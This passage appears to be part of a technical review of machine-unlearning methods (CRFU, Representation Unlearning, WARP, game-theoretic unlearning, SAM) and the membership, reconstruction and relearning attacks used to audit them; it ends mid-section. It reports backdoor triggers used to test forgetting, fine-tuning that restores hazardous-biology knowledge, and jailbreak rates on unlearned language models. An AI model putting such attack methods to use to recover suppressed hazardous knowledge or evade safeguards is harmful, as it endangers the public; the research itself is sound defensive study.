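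At β_u = 0.1, then, most of the forgetting has to come from the label term. This term is the loss that gradient ascent uses, so it can ruin the model if training goes on too long. When β_u was 1, the model's accuracy on handwritten digits collapsed soon after it forgot the removed data. With β_u = 0.01, the model forgot the data while its accuracy was still close to the original, and accuracy then declined slowly. A small β_u gives the developer more time to notice the damage and stop training.

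### Protection and accuracy as compression increases

Wang and colleagues tested the defence by removing nine samples from image classifiers and running two attacks that compare the model before and after the removal. One attack tried to detect the removed images and the other tried to reconstruct them. The researchers gave both attacks the representation Z, although an outsider would normally see only the model's answers. Z contains at least as much information about an input as the answers do, because the predictor works from Z alone.

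The table shows the results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). A higher reconstruction error means better protection, but errors can't be compared between the two datasets.

| β | MNIST: attack AUC | MNIST: reconstruction error | MNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack AUC | CIFAR-10: reconstruction error | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.674 | 231 | 97.45% | 0.821 | 1,174 | 84.75% |
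| 0.001 | 0.653 | 252 | 97.32% | 0.810 | 1,181 | 84.75% |
| 0.01 | 0.573 | 313 | 96.99% | 0.769 | 1,189 | 84.00% |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 479 | 96.45% | 0.669 | 1,268 | 83.96% |
| 1 | 0.515 | 668 | 95.75% | 0.571 | 1,550 | 82.95% |

On the digit images, the strongest compression reduced the membership attack almost to random guessing and nearly tripled the reconstruction error, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Results were similar on pictures of clothing, where the attack's AUC fell from 0.656 to 0.515 and accuracy fell from 87.95% to 86.15%. This is a much better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than differential privacy achieved in the experiments on retrained models, although those experiments used different attacks and larger deletions.

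The photographs were harder to protect than the digits. Even at β = 1, the attack did better than guessing, and the reconstruction error rose by only about a third. At β = 0.01, which protected the digits fairly well, the AUC for the photographs was still 0.769.

The paper also uses the β = 0 row to represent two earlier unlearning methods, on the grounds that they don't compress the representation either. The roughly 200% improvement it reports for reconstruction on MNIST therefore comes from comparing CRFU with and without compression.

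The researchers also don't report whether the model had forgotten the nine samples. A model that forgets little also changes little, so an attack that compares the versions before and after unlearning will fail even if compression hides nothing. Raising β makes incomplete unlearning more likely, because the label term then changes the encoder less. Some of the protection at β = 1 could therefore come from incomplete unlearning.

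They did check forgetting in a separate test that removed 6% of the training data. Before training, they had added a trigger, or backdoor, to the images they planned to remove, so the original model learned to link it with a chosen label. They ran unlearning until the trigger worked on fewer than 2% of those images. Random guessing would give the chosen label 10% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, CRFU took less than a second, while retraining took almost nine minutes. But CRFU lowered the model's accuracy from 81.16% to 75.17%, while the retrained model reached 86.65%. The original model was less accurate than the retrained one because it had learned from the images with triggers. The two rival methods were slightly less accurate than CRFU, at 74.32% and 74.16%. CRFU was also less accurate than retraining on the other datasets, by about 3 points on the digits, 6 on the clothing and 9 on a second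 set of photographs.

This test used much weaker compression, with β = 0.0001 on both sets of photographs. In the nine-sample test on CIFAR-10, even a β ten times higher lowered the attacks' AUC only from 0.821 to 0.810. The results for good protection and for large deletion therefore come from different models. Nobody has reported how accurate a strongly compressed model would be after losing 6% of its data, or how well it would resist attack.

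### Gaps in the theory

Wang and colleagues also claim to prove that applying CRFU to a trained model is equivalent to retraining it without the forget set. Let X_r be the retained inputs and X_e the removed ones. Their proof adds the loss from the original training to the CRFU loss. For the representation, leaving out β, this gives

I(X_r; Z) + 2 · I(X_e; Z) + KL divergence from the old representation ≥ I(X_r; Z)

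Retraining would minimise the right-hand side, subject to good predictions. The left-hand side is an upper bound on the right-hand side, and according to the proof, minimising one is equivalent to minimising the other.

That doesn't follow, because an upper bound can have its minimum somewhere else. For example, (w − 1)² is lowest at w = 1. Adding 2w² gives an upper bound, but (w − 1)² + 2w² is lowest at w = 1/3. To prove equivalence, the researchers would have to show that the extra terms leave the minimum in the same place. Even if they did, the developer minimises the training loss first and the CRFU loss later, rather than their sum, so nothing keeps the training loss low during unlearning.

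CRFU is also designed to produce a different result from retraining. Ideally, its representation would contain no information about the labels of the removed images. But a model retrained without one photograph of a cat will usually still classify it as a cat, because it was trained on many others. The retrained CIFAR-10 model correctly classified almost 87% of images it had never seen, and it should do about as well on ordinary images from the forget set. If an unlearned model gets most of them wrong, it has over-unlearned, which can itself reveal the deletion. The backdoor test can't detect this problem, because neither a retrained model nor an over-unlearned one gives the planted labels.

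The argument for privacy has a different flaw. According to Wang and colleagues, the most that an attacker can learn by comparing the two versions is the difference between two mutual informations:

I(X; Z) − I(X_r; Z) = I(X_e; Z)

Cohen and colleagues illustrate differencing attacks with two random strings that serve as a counterexample. Neither string alone carries any information about the deleted record, so the difference is zero, but together they reveal all four of the record's bits.

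If Z is what the attacker sees before the deletion and Z′ is what the attacker sees afterwards, the correct formula is

I(X_e; Z, Z′) = I(X_e; Z) + I(X_e; Z′ | Z)

The last term is the information Z′ adds for someone who already knows Z. For the strings, it is four bits. Making each version uninformative on its own doesn't keep this term small.

A more basic problem is that I(X; Z) measures how much a representation reveals about its input, whereas deletion leaks information through a training record's effect on the model's weights, which can also change the model's answers to other inputs. Someone trying to reconstruct a removed image doesn't have it, so they query the model with their own images. Someone testing for membership already has the record and only wants to know whether the model trained on it.

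Compression may still help, because a model that discards incidental detail has less opportunity to memorise it. The falling AUCs suggest that compression does help, but they cover only the attacks tested, and the theory doesn't limit what a better attack could achieve.

The penalties reported in the experiments don't set an upper limit on what Z reveals about an image either. For the digits at β = 1, the paper reports a KL divergence of 0.14 nats, or about 0.2 bits. If that were the total, Z could carry no more than 0.2 bits about an image, but naming one of ten digits with 95.75% accuracy takes at least 2.9 bits. The figure may be an average per dimension, or the accuracy may come from using the mean of each distribution instead of a random draw from it. In either case, the figure doesn't show how little the model reveals.

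### What compression leaves exposed

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even if CRFU worked perfectly, someone could still infer the removed labels. In a hospital's model, the label may be the patient's diagnosis. Compression also has to keep any detail that helps to predict the label. For example, a model that identifies people from photographs has to keep their faces, even if it discards the background. Wang and colleagues suggest differential privacy as a possible remedy for label leakage, but Xue and colleagues warn that it may make a model unusable.

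They leave adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker could, for example, repeat a query many times. With a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.95, a single draw hardly reveals the mean, but the average of 10,000 draws would usually be within about 0.02 of it. If the service draws new noise for every answer, averaging the answers might remove some of the protection. If it uses the mean each time, there is no noise to remove.

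CRFU also assumes that the attacker sees only the model's answers. It offers no guarantee against someone who has the weights from before and after the deletion, such as the hosting company in the attack by Hu and colleagues. Qian and colleagues tested CRFU independently as part of a wider comparison and concluded that existing defences had limited effectiveness.

CRFU works only if the developer trained the original model with a bottleneck. A developer with an ordinary model would have to train a new one before using the method. If the first deletion request had already arrived, they could leave the forget set out of that training, which would be exact unlearning. The method therefore suits developers who plan for deletions from the start. Its tests cover only small image classifiers.

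*BlindU* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) keeps this requirement and adapts the idea to hide removed data from the company that runs the model. Hiding the data matters in federated learning, where people help to train a shared model without handing over their data. The person who wants a deletion downloads the encoder, compresses the data on their own device, and uploads only the representations and their labels, which the company uses to unlearn. Compression keeps whatever is relevant to the task, so BlindU also hides a random selection of each input's features before compressing it, but it doesn't hide the labels from the company.

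### Forgetting by changing only the representation

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, also forget by compression, but their method works on models trained in the ordinary way. They leave all the weights unchanged and insert a small extra function, f, just before the final layer. It takes the representation z of an input and replaces it with f(z). They train f to minimise

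average of ½ · ‖f(z) − z‖² on the retain set + β · average of ½ · ‖f(z) − z*‖² on the forget set

where z* is the representation of a random record from the whole training set. On the retain set, the function should change nothing. On the forget set, the loss is lowest when f moves every representation to the average of all the training data, where nothing distinguishes one record from another.

This worked well for removing whole classes. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy on a removed class fell from 94.4% to 1.9%, while its accuracy on the other classes was 93.5%, close to the retrained model's 94.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs with 200 classes, unlearning was 233 times as fast as retraining.

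Removing individual records worked less well. Almudévar and Ortega removed a random 10% of the training images and ran a membership attack on the unlearned model. They aimed to match the attack's score on the retrained model, which was above the 50% expected from guessing even though that model had never seen the removed images.

| Dataset | Attack accuracy before unlearning | After Representation Unlearning | After retraining |
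|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.0% | 57.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 70.9% | 68.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.2% | 75.6% | 73.0% |

On the first two datasets, Almudévar and Ortega's results are closer to those of the model before any unlearning than to those of a retrained model, although they write that their results closely match retraining. Simply training the CIFAR-10 model further on the retain set brought the attack down to 54.4%, and the model still classified 98% of the retained images correctly.

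The difference between classes and individual records probably arises because f was linear in these tests. The images of one class form a cluster, which a linear function can move without disturbing other classes much. Randomly chosen images lie among retained images of the same class, so a linear function that moves them also moves their neighbours.

A second version needs only the forget set and uses the final layer's weights for each class in place of the retained data. Its f is more flexible, with a hidden layer. Its attack accuracies on the three datasets were 55.2%, 70.3% and 74.3%, all somewhat closer to those of retraining than the first version's.

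More pressure to forget can defeat the attack, but it also leaves the model nearly useless. When Almudévar and Ortega raised β from 0.001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the attack's accuracy fell to about 50%. The model's accuracy on the retained images fell from 100% to between 12% and 14%, close to the 10% that guessing would give.

CRFU was tested only against attacks that compare two versions of a model. Representation Unlearning was tested only against a membership attack on the unlearned model, not against a reconstruction attack. The results therefore don't show how well either method would resist the attacks used on the other.

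Representation Unlearning also offers no protection once someone has the weights. The original model is intact underneath the added function, so the encoder still holds everything it learned from the forget set. According to *POUR*, another study of unlearning in image models, existing methods often have a similar weakness because they change the final classifier and leave the internal representations unchanged. Almudévar and Ortega suggest training the whole encoder with the same losses to remove the information from the weights, but this would take much more computation and they haven't tested it.

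## Does training against a membership-inference attacker protect the erased data?

Training against a membership-inference attacker makes that attacker less successful, but another attack may still work. The developer runs an attack during unlearning and adjusts the model until the attack can hardly distinguish removed records from records the model never saw. In published tests, this made some attacks little better than guessing while modestly reducing the model's accuracy. But audits that test each record separately have detected removed records in models that had looked private under simpler tests.

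### A game between an unlearner and an auditor

*Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (Di, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats unlearning as a Stackelberg game, in which the unlearner moves first by releasing a model and an auditor responds with the best membership test it can build. Because the unlearner can anticipate this response, it looks for a model on which even the best test does badly.

The auditor collects the model's outputs on the removed records and on an equal number of records the model never saw. It trains a classifier on some of these outputs to tell the two groups apart, then scores the classifier on the rest. Let w be the model's weights and a the classifier's settings. The unlearner chooses w to minimise

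retain loss(w) + α · audit score(w, a*(w))

where a*(w) is the setting of a that best separates the two groups when the model has weights w. The objective has two levels because each choice of w requires solving the auditor's problem first. α sets how much the unlearner cares about defeating the audit. Unlike gradient ascent, this objective doesn't push the model to get the removed records wrong.

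To improve the weights by gradient descent, the unlearner must compute how a small change in them would affect the audit score. The change shifts the model's outputs, so the auditor trains a slightly different classifier, which gets a different score. Retraining the classifier for every possible change would take far too long. Di and colleagues instead differentiate a known equation that the best classifier satisfies, which shows how the classifier changes when the outputs change.

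Suppose the auditor separates the groups with a threshold halfway between their average losses. If the removed records average 0.2 and the unseen ones 0.6, the threshold is 0.4. Raising the removed records' average by 0.1 raises the threshold by 0.05, and the unlearner can work this out without rerunning the audit. The auditor in the experiments is a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary and as wide a margin as possible. Its equations are more complicated, but the unlearner can still calculate how the boundary moves without rerunning the audit.

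Di and colleagues removed a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs from an image classifier. The auditor's AUC was 0.513 after their method, 0.508 after retraining, and 0.546 after only training the model further on the retain set. Their method took about a minute and a half, compared with 15 minutes for retraining, but accuracy on new images was lower, at 89.4% compared with 92.9% after retraining.

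The auditor was weak, however. After gradient ascent, the model still classified 99.95% of the removed images correctly, compared with 93% of new ones, so it had forgotten almost nothing. Yet the auditor's AUC on that model was only 0.561. Since the auditor could barely detect the removed images even there, its failure to detect them in another model is poor evidence of privacy. The model from the game was also about four points more accurate on the removed images than on new ones, whereas the retrained model was slightly less accurate on the removed images.

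It is also unclear how much the auditor contributed. Including it lowered the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-100, but increasing α from 0.05 to 5 did not consistently bring the results closer to those of the retrained model. Di and colleagues ruled out neural-network auditors as generally too slow, and left other combinations of unlearning method and attack for later work.

The test is meaningful only when the removed and unseen records are of the same kind. When the researchers removed a whole class, the auditor's AUC was about 0.99 or higher even after retraining. The auditor was comparing images of one class with images of others, which are easy to tell apart regardless of what the model has unlearned.

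### Training against an attacker who sees both versions

The auditor in that game sees only the unlearned model. *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that trains against Chen and colleagues' two-version attack. The method alternates between two modules that adjust the same weights.

The unlearning module moves first. It brings the unlearned model's answers closer to those of a reference model, which the developer trains on only 20% of the retain set because unlearning is meant to avoid full retraining. A model trained on so little data is a poor guide to accuracy, so the module also lowers the unlearned model's classification error on the retain set.

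The privacy module then runs the attack on the removed records. Let p be the attack's estimate of the probability that a record was in the original training data and then removed. The module minimises

|p − 0.5|

so that the attack is as unsure as possible about each removed record. Both modules work for the developer. The attack model is trained in advance, and the algorithm does not update it as the unlearned model changes, whereas the auditor of Di and colleagues always gives its best reply.

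On census data, the attack's predicted probabilities were on average about 0.5 away from 0.5 after retraining, so it was almost certain about the removed records. Training against the attacker reduced this distance to below 0.1, but on three image datasets it was still about 0.2. Accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of that of the retrained models, and unlearning the image models was 11 to 38 times as fast as retraining them. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about practical models, because the original model classified only 56% of images correctly.

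A target of 0.5 does not by itself protect the removed records. Suppose the attack gives every removed record a probability of exactly 0.5 and every unseen record 0.1. The privacy loss is zero, but an attacker who flags everything above 0.3 catches every removed record and no unseen ones, for an AUC of 1. To prevent this, the developer would have to make the scores of removed and unseen records overlap, but the loss does not include unseen records.

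Liu and colleagues also ran an ordinary membership attack, which uses one model at a time, and the results point to the same problem. The attack succeeded on 48% to 62% of the randomly removed records after retraining, roughly what guessing would give, and on 0% to 4% after the game. They take the lower figure to mean that the model contains less information about the records. But it is also far below the figure for the retrained model, which may be a sign of over-unlearning. If the attack still labels about half of unseen records as members, a record that it confidently calls a non-member is more likely to be a removed one.

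The paper also states a theorem that, for some positive k, the attack's probability lies between 0.5 − k and 0.5 + k. Any probability satisfies this when k = 0.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing about privacy. The proof also assumes that the average probability is 0.5, which is what the method is supposed to achieve.

### Moving the weights without changing the answers

Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, add a defence to existing unlearning methods instead of training against a particular attack. They trace the leakage to two causes. One is that some records have large gradients, so adding or removing them changes the weights a lot. In their tests, records with larger gradients were easier to identify after unlearning.

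The other cause is that approximate unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, which makes the reconstruction attack by Hu and colleagues possible. If the weights also moved a long way for unrelated reasons, the gradients would be harder to pick out.

A neural network's weights can change, and its gradient can shrink, while its outputs stay the same. For example, suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, with an incoming weight of 6 and an outgoing weight of 1. It multiplies a positive input by 6, and still does if both weights become √6, or about 2.45. For an input of 1, the squared gradient of the output with respect to the two weights is the sum of their squares, which falls from 37 to 12.

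WARP looks for moves of this kind during unlearning. It minimises

sum of squared gradients on the forget set − β · squared distance from the original weights

as long as the loss on the retain set rises by no more than a small tolerance. β sets how much distance counts. Maheri and colleagues carry out the moves in two ways. One rescales neurons, as in the example. The main version finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in each layer's inputs on retained data, typically 95% to 99%, and allows only weight changes that leave the layer's response to those patterns alone. Answers on retained data then barely change, but answers on other inputs can. This matters for an attacker who sees only the answers, because rescaling a finished model leaves every answer as it was and so can't hide anything from them.

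Maheri and colleagues tested the main version of WARP on six approximate unlearning methods after removing about 1% of CIFAR-10. Their attacker had the weights from before and after unlearning and looked for records whose gradients had changed unusually. WARP lowered the attack's AUC for all six methods. At best, the AUC fell from 0.659 to 0.533, which removes about 79% of the attack's advantage over guessing, not the 92% given in the abstract. For the most exposed method, it fell only from 0.938 to 0.907. Accuracy on new images dropped by about one point for one method and hardly changed for the others.

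The rescaling version also made images harder to reconstruct. In the test, an attacker had the weights from before and after unlearning, and the label of one removed ImageNet photograph. The attacker first filtered out the part of the weight change that came from retained data, then searched for an image that would account for the rest. WARP roughly doubled the reconstruction's average squared error, from 0.10 to 0.21.

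Maheri and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack that searched for the image and the rescaling factors together. It recovered more when the factors varied little. At the widest spread tested, which the main reconstruction test also used, it did no better than the attack that ignored rescaling. Dividing each new weight by the old one may be a more direct way to find the factors. If unlearning itself changes most weights only slightly, the result would roughly equal the defence's rescaling factor. In the example, the incoming weight went from 6 to 2.45, a factor of 0.41. They don't report trying this.

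### Why an average near 0.5 can hide exposed records

Suppose an attacker scores 1,000 removed records and 1,000 records that the model never saw. Twenty of the removed records get higher scores than every unseen record. The scores of the other 980 are no different from those of unseen records. The AUC is

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51

which looks like guessing. Yet the attacker can set a threshold that identifies 20 people without a single false alarm. For those 20 the protection has failed completely, and the average hides it. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of removed records an attack finds while wrongly flagging, say, 1% of unseen ones.

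The attack can also be too crude. An ordinary membership attack applies one rule to every record, although some records are much harder for the model than others. A model may make a confident prediction for a clear photograph that was not in its training data and an uncertain one for a blurred photograph that was. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) calls single-rule attacks "population attacks" and compares them with U-LiRA, which adapts an earlier membership attack to unlearning and makes a separate rule for each record.

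For each record, the attacker trains many shadow models, some with the record and some without it, and then unlearns the record from those trained with it. The attacker measures each model's confidence in the record's correct label, on a scale that spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, and fits a bell curve to each group. The attacker then checks which curve better explains the real model's confidence.

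For example, suppose the curve for models that never saw a photograph has a mean of 1, the curve for models that unlearned it has a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the real model scores 2.8, that score is about 600 times as likely under the second curve. A population attack could miss the unlearning, because 2.8 may be an ordinary score for easier photographs.

The test takes a lot of computation because the attacker must train and unlearn many models. It also assumes that the attacker knows the training and unlearning methods and has similar data. Few real attackers would have all of this. Hayes and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that privacy concerns the worst case, and that most unlearning methods are presented without specifying which attacker they are meant to stop.

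### What per-record audits found

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and removed 200 images of one class at a time, which gave 10,240 unlearned models for each method. Before unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, so the methods seemed to work well, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population attack's. Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so the population attack, which takes less compute, can still help a developer choose between them.

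The protection was also uneven. With every method, some images became easier to identify after unlearning. Some retained images became more exposed too. U-LiRA did better on nearly 70% of retained images after one method, which combines gradient ascent and a retain loss, was applied. This was probably because the extra training on the retain set made the model fit those images more closely.

The same thing happened with a language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 they had written themselves, which contained random strings, invented private facts or false answers. They then unlearned one kind at a time. For the private facts and false answers, the U-LiRA attack's accuracy never dropped below 80%. For the random strings, one method worked best after two passes through the data. With further unlearning, the model gave the strings such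 low probabilities that they stood out again.

Much of the difficulty arises because records' influence on the model fades at different speeds, but the developer stops unlearning all of them at the same moment. Stopping when the average looks right can leave some records under-unlearned and others over-unlearned, and a population attack may not detect either group.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that U-LiRA still underestimates the leak, because it tests randomly chosen records and most of those are fairly safe. The paper's audit, RULI, also builds a separate test for each record, but targets the vulnerable ones. The attacker can query only the unlearned model, not the original. The developer runs another test to measure how closely the unlearned model matches a retrained one. The two measures can differ,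 because an attacker might fail to detect a record's presence even though the unlearned model still treats that record differently than a retrained model would.

RULI found at least 20% of the targeted images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at a false-positive rate of 1%, when tested against a method based on gradient ascent. It found up to 54% of the targeted seven-word sequences removed from a language model. These records were chosen deliberately, so the figures don't measure the risk to a typical person.

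How certain an attacker can be also depends on the share of candidate records that were removed. If an attack flags 20% of removed records and 1% of unseen ones, and there are equal numbers of each, about 95% of the records it flags were removed. If only one candidate in a hundred was removed, that figure falls to about 17%.

Maheri and colleagues ran U-LiRA on models with and without WARP. Their shadow models used the same defence as the model under attack, which adapted the attack to that defence. The attacker saw only the unlearned model's outputs. The table gives the AUC for all removed images and for the 1% that the original model had memorised most strongly.

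| Unlearning method | All removed images, without → with WARP | Most memorised 1%, without → with WARP |
|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | 0.545 → 0.516 | 0.649 → 0.598 |
| SCRUB | 0.543 → 0.526 | 0.710 → 0.610 |
| SalUn | 0.572 → 0.565 | 0.910 → 0.826 |
| PGU | 0.636 → 0.631 | 0.910 → 0.875 |
| BadTeacher | 0.725 → 0.661 | 0.902 → 0.865 |
| SRF-ON | 0.509 → 0.506 | 0.518 → 0.501 |

WARP helped in every case, but the averages can hide leakage of the most memorised images. SalUn with WARP has an average AUC of 0.565, close to guessing, yet the attack ranks its most memorised images well above unseen ones. With PGU and WARP, the attack still found 43% of the most memorised images at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 51% without WARP. SRF-ON is the exception, with scores near 0.5 in both columns. But when the attacker also had both sets of weights, the AUC for SRF-ON was 0.670, and WARP lowered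 it only to 0.629.

Maheri and colleagues also compared WARP with adding random noise during unlearning. At almost the same accuracy, the attack's AUC on the most memorised images was 0.935 with noise and 0.598 with NegGrad+ and WARP. Much of that difference comes from the choice of unlearning method, since the AUC was 0.649 with NegGrad+ alone. The noise gave no formal guarantee because the original model had not been trained with differential privacy.

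The Reminiscence Attack, published in 2025, detects traces of removed data that a model's ordinary answers may not reveal. It fine-tunes the unlearned model and infers from the model's response which data the developer removed. The traces appeared across different model designs and approximate unlearning methods, even in models whose outputs resembled those of a retrained one. A model can therefore pass an audit of its answers even though someone with its weights could still infer which data was removed.

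### Retraining the defence against each new audit

A developer can respond by adding each new audit to the training game. Di and colleagues designed their framework to accept different attacks, so in principle a stronger auditor could replace the linear one. WARP also lowered the scores of a version of U-LiRA adapted to WARP, which suggests defences can make progress against strong audits.

Hayes and colleagues made the one direct attempt to train against U-LiRA, with less encouraging results. They changed an unlearning method so that it stopped unlearning each random string once the string's probability had fallen to the average for models never trained on it. But unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probabilities of the finished ones, probably because the model was learning to assign a low probability to any random string. At the end, U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of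 the time. This was a simple attempt on one kind of data, so a better method might still work.

Even if training against an attacker lowers the attacker's accuracy, it might only exploit a weakness in the audit. U-LiRA assumes that a record's scores follow a bell curve. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the scores after unlearning had two separate peaks, but almost the same mean and variance as the scores of models that never saw the record. U-LiRA was right only 58% of the time, while a test that made no assumption about the scores' shape was right nearly 80% of the time on the same data. A developer who trained against U-LiRA could end up with scores like these, and the audit would show an improvement even though the record was still easy to identify.

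An attack can prove that a model leaks at least a certain amount, but it can't set an upper limit on the leak, even when it fails. The (ε, δ) condition of Guo and colleagues does set one. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, someone who sees only the final model can correctly tell unlearning from retraining at most 52.5% of the time, if both were equally likely beforehand. Training against an auditor gives no such limit, however many audits the developer includes.

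Retraining also comes too late for models that are already public. In the game, the auditor replies once, with a kind of attack that the unlearner knows in advance. A real attacker can keep a copy of a released model, or save its answers, and wait for a better attack. The developer can strengthen the next version, but that does not protect the people whose records the old copy exposes, and releasing it gives an attacker another version to compare.

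## Does a flatter loss surface stop forgotten knowledge from being relearned?

A flatter loss surface slows relearning but doesn't stop it. In a test on hazardous biology, a flattened model kept about nine tenths of its forgetting when an attacker fine-tuned it on 20 samples, but only about a quarter with 60. Relearning tests like this one measure whether a subject stays suppressed, so they don't show whether people's records are private.

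The main method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a model so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. Researchers first used it to help ordinary models perform better on new data. Fan and colleagues combined it with NPO to make unlearning harder to undo.

### From the worst small shift to a penalty on the gradient

Relearning fine-tunes an unlearned model, which shifts its weights from w to w + δ. Let ℓ(w) be the forget loss, which is low when the model does badly on the forget set. Relearning succeeds if ℓ(w + δ) is high. Ordinary NPO lowers the loss at w but doesn't limit how steeply it rises nearby.

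With SAM, the developer instead minimises

[largest ℓ(w + δ) over all shifts with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ] + λ · retain loss(w)

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. The radius ρ sets how large a shift the developer prepares for.

Searching for the exact worst shift at every training step would take too long, so SAM treats the loss as a straight slope over short distances:

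ℓ(w + δ) ≈ ℓ(w) + g · δ

The gradient g points in the direction in which the forget loss rises fastest. For a shift of a given length, g · δ is largest when δ points the same way as g, so the worst shift is

δ* = ρ · g/‖g‖

Since g · g/‖g‖ = ‖g‖, substituting this shift gives

ℓ(w + δ*) ≈ ℓ(w) + ρ‖g‖

For example, if a model has two weights and g = (3, 4), then ‖g‖ = 5. With ρ = 0.01, the worst shift is (0.006, 0.008), which raises the loss by about 0.05.

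NPO with SAM therefore minimises the NPO loss plus a penalty on the size of its gradient. At each step, the developer computes this gradient, temporarily moves the weights by δ*, and computes the gradient again there. The developer then restores the original weights w and updates them using the second gradient and the gradient of the retain loss.

The extra gradient makes each training step slower. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, measured 11.1 seconds per step for NPO with SAM and 7.7 seconds for NPO with a retain loss.

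### How far flatness reaches

Suppose a model has a single weight, and its forget loss has two equally low minima, one sharp and one flat. Moving the weight a distance x from a minimum raises the loss by ½ · c · x², where c is the curvature. The curvature is 100 at the sharp minimum and 1 at the flat one.

| Shift | Rise at the sharp minimum | Rise at the flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
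| 1 | 50 | 0.5 |

With ρ = 0.1, the SAM objective favours the flat minimum, where the worst shift raises the loss by only 0.005. But an attacker who moves the weight ten times as far raises the loss there by 0.5, as much as the shorter shift does at the sharp minimum. Raising the loss by h takes a shift of √(2h/c), where c is the curvature, so cutting the curvature by a factor of 100 makes the attacker move the weight ten times as far but doesn't make the forgetting permanent.

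The distance can also be short by the standards of ordinary fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01 and trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.00001. Early in training, AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. In a model with seven billion weights, that adds up to a shift of length

0.00001 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.84

or 84 times ρ. An attacker with the same settings could leave the protected neighbourhood in a single step. Most of that movement probably has little effect on the forgotten text, so the attack needn't succeed so quickly. But the defence works only if the surface stays flat well beyond ρ, and the objective doesn't require that.

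Another problem is that SAM flattens the NPO loss, by penalising its gradient, whereas an attacker who fine-tunes the model lowers the ordinary training loss. NPO's fading factor shrinks the NPO gradient but not the attacker's, so once the factor for a text has fallen to 0.02, the attacker's gradient on that text is about 50 times as large as the one SAM penalises. The penalty may therefore be small only because the text has become improbable, and the model could still be easy to retrain.

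### Relearning hazardous biology

Fan and colleagues tested the defence on Zephyr-7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, using the biology questions from WMDP. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 26% of the questions correctly both with and without SAM, almost exactly what guessing would give. They then fine-tuned both versions on small samples from the forget set.

To see how much forgetting an attack undoes, the score has to be compared with the original model's. Relearning without a defence brings the score down to 0.36 or 0.37 and no further, so 0.36 is a reasonable estimate for the original model. The share of forgetting undone is then

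(0.74 − score after relearning) / (0.74 − 0.36)

| Relearning samples | NPO: score | NPO: forgetting undone | NPO with SAM: score | NPO with SAM: forgetting undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.57 | 45% | 0.70 | 11% |
| 40 | 0.39 | 92% | 0.50 | 63% |
| 60 | 0.37 | 97% | 0.45 | 76% |

SAM helped most against the smallest attack. Its lead over plain NPO was 0.13 with 20 samples, 0.11 with 40 and 0.08 with 60. If the score falls evenly between the measured points, it reaches 0.45 after about 33 samples with plain NPO, and adding SAM delays this to 60. But 60 samples is still very few for anyone who can fine-tune the model.

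Fan and colleagues tried other ways to flatten the surface and found that they consistently made relearning harder too:

- A gradient penalty adds the size of the gradient directly to the loss.
- Curvature regularisation penalises how much the gradient changes after a small shift.
- Randomised smoothing lowers the average loss over random shifts instead of the worst case.
- Weight averaging combines the weights from many points along the training run, which tends to give a flatter solution.

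Random shifts to a model's weights can easily miss a dangerous direction. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, and its loss surface has curvature 100 in one direction and none in the others. A shift of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the steep direction, but by only 0.0005 on average in a random direction. SAM is more likely to find the steep direction because it follows the gradient, and an attacker's fine-tuning also follows a gradient.

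If ρ is too small, the loss surface is hardly flatter than before. At ρ = 0.1, Fan and colleagues' results show a loss of general ability, not the failure of unlearning that they report. The straight-slope approximation also gets worse as ρ grows, because it leaves out the term ½ · c · ρ². With a curvature c of 100, that term is 0.005 at ρ = 0.01 and 0.5 at ρ = 0.1.

Later tests have been less favourable. A comparison from May 2026 found SAM's gains inconsistent. On PrivUB, a benchmark of attacks on unlearned models, SAM gave less protection as the attacker used more samples.

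Fan and colleagues also report that smoothing helps against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Yan and colleagues found no advantage from smoothing over plain NPO when they tested the language model Llama-2-7B on hazardous biology. When the attacker supplied the first 15 words or word fragments of the model's answer, the model gave a harmful response 33% of the time with SAM and 32% without it, compared with 38% before unlearning. In conversations of several turns, the rates were 24% with SAM, 22% without it and 24% before unlearning. Automatically generated prompts almost never worked against either unlearned model.

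### Collapse and recovery on the Harry Potter books

Fan and colleagues report that smoothing made relearning harder on both MUSE and WMDP. Yan and colleagues ran a similar test on the Harry Potter books and found that a model unlearned with SAM temporarily lost much of its ability to answer questions about the retain set.

PRISM is the paper's own method. The table gives word-overlap scores from 0 to 100. Lower is better for recitation and forget-set questions, which measure what the attacker recovers, and higher is better for retain-set questions.

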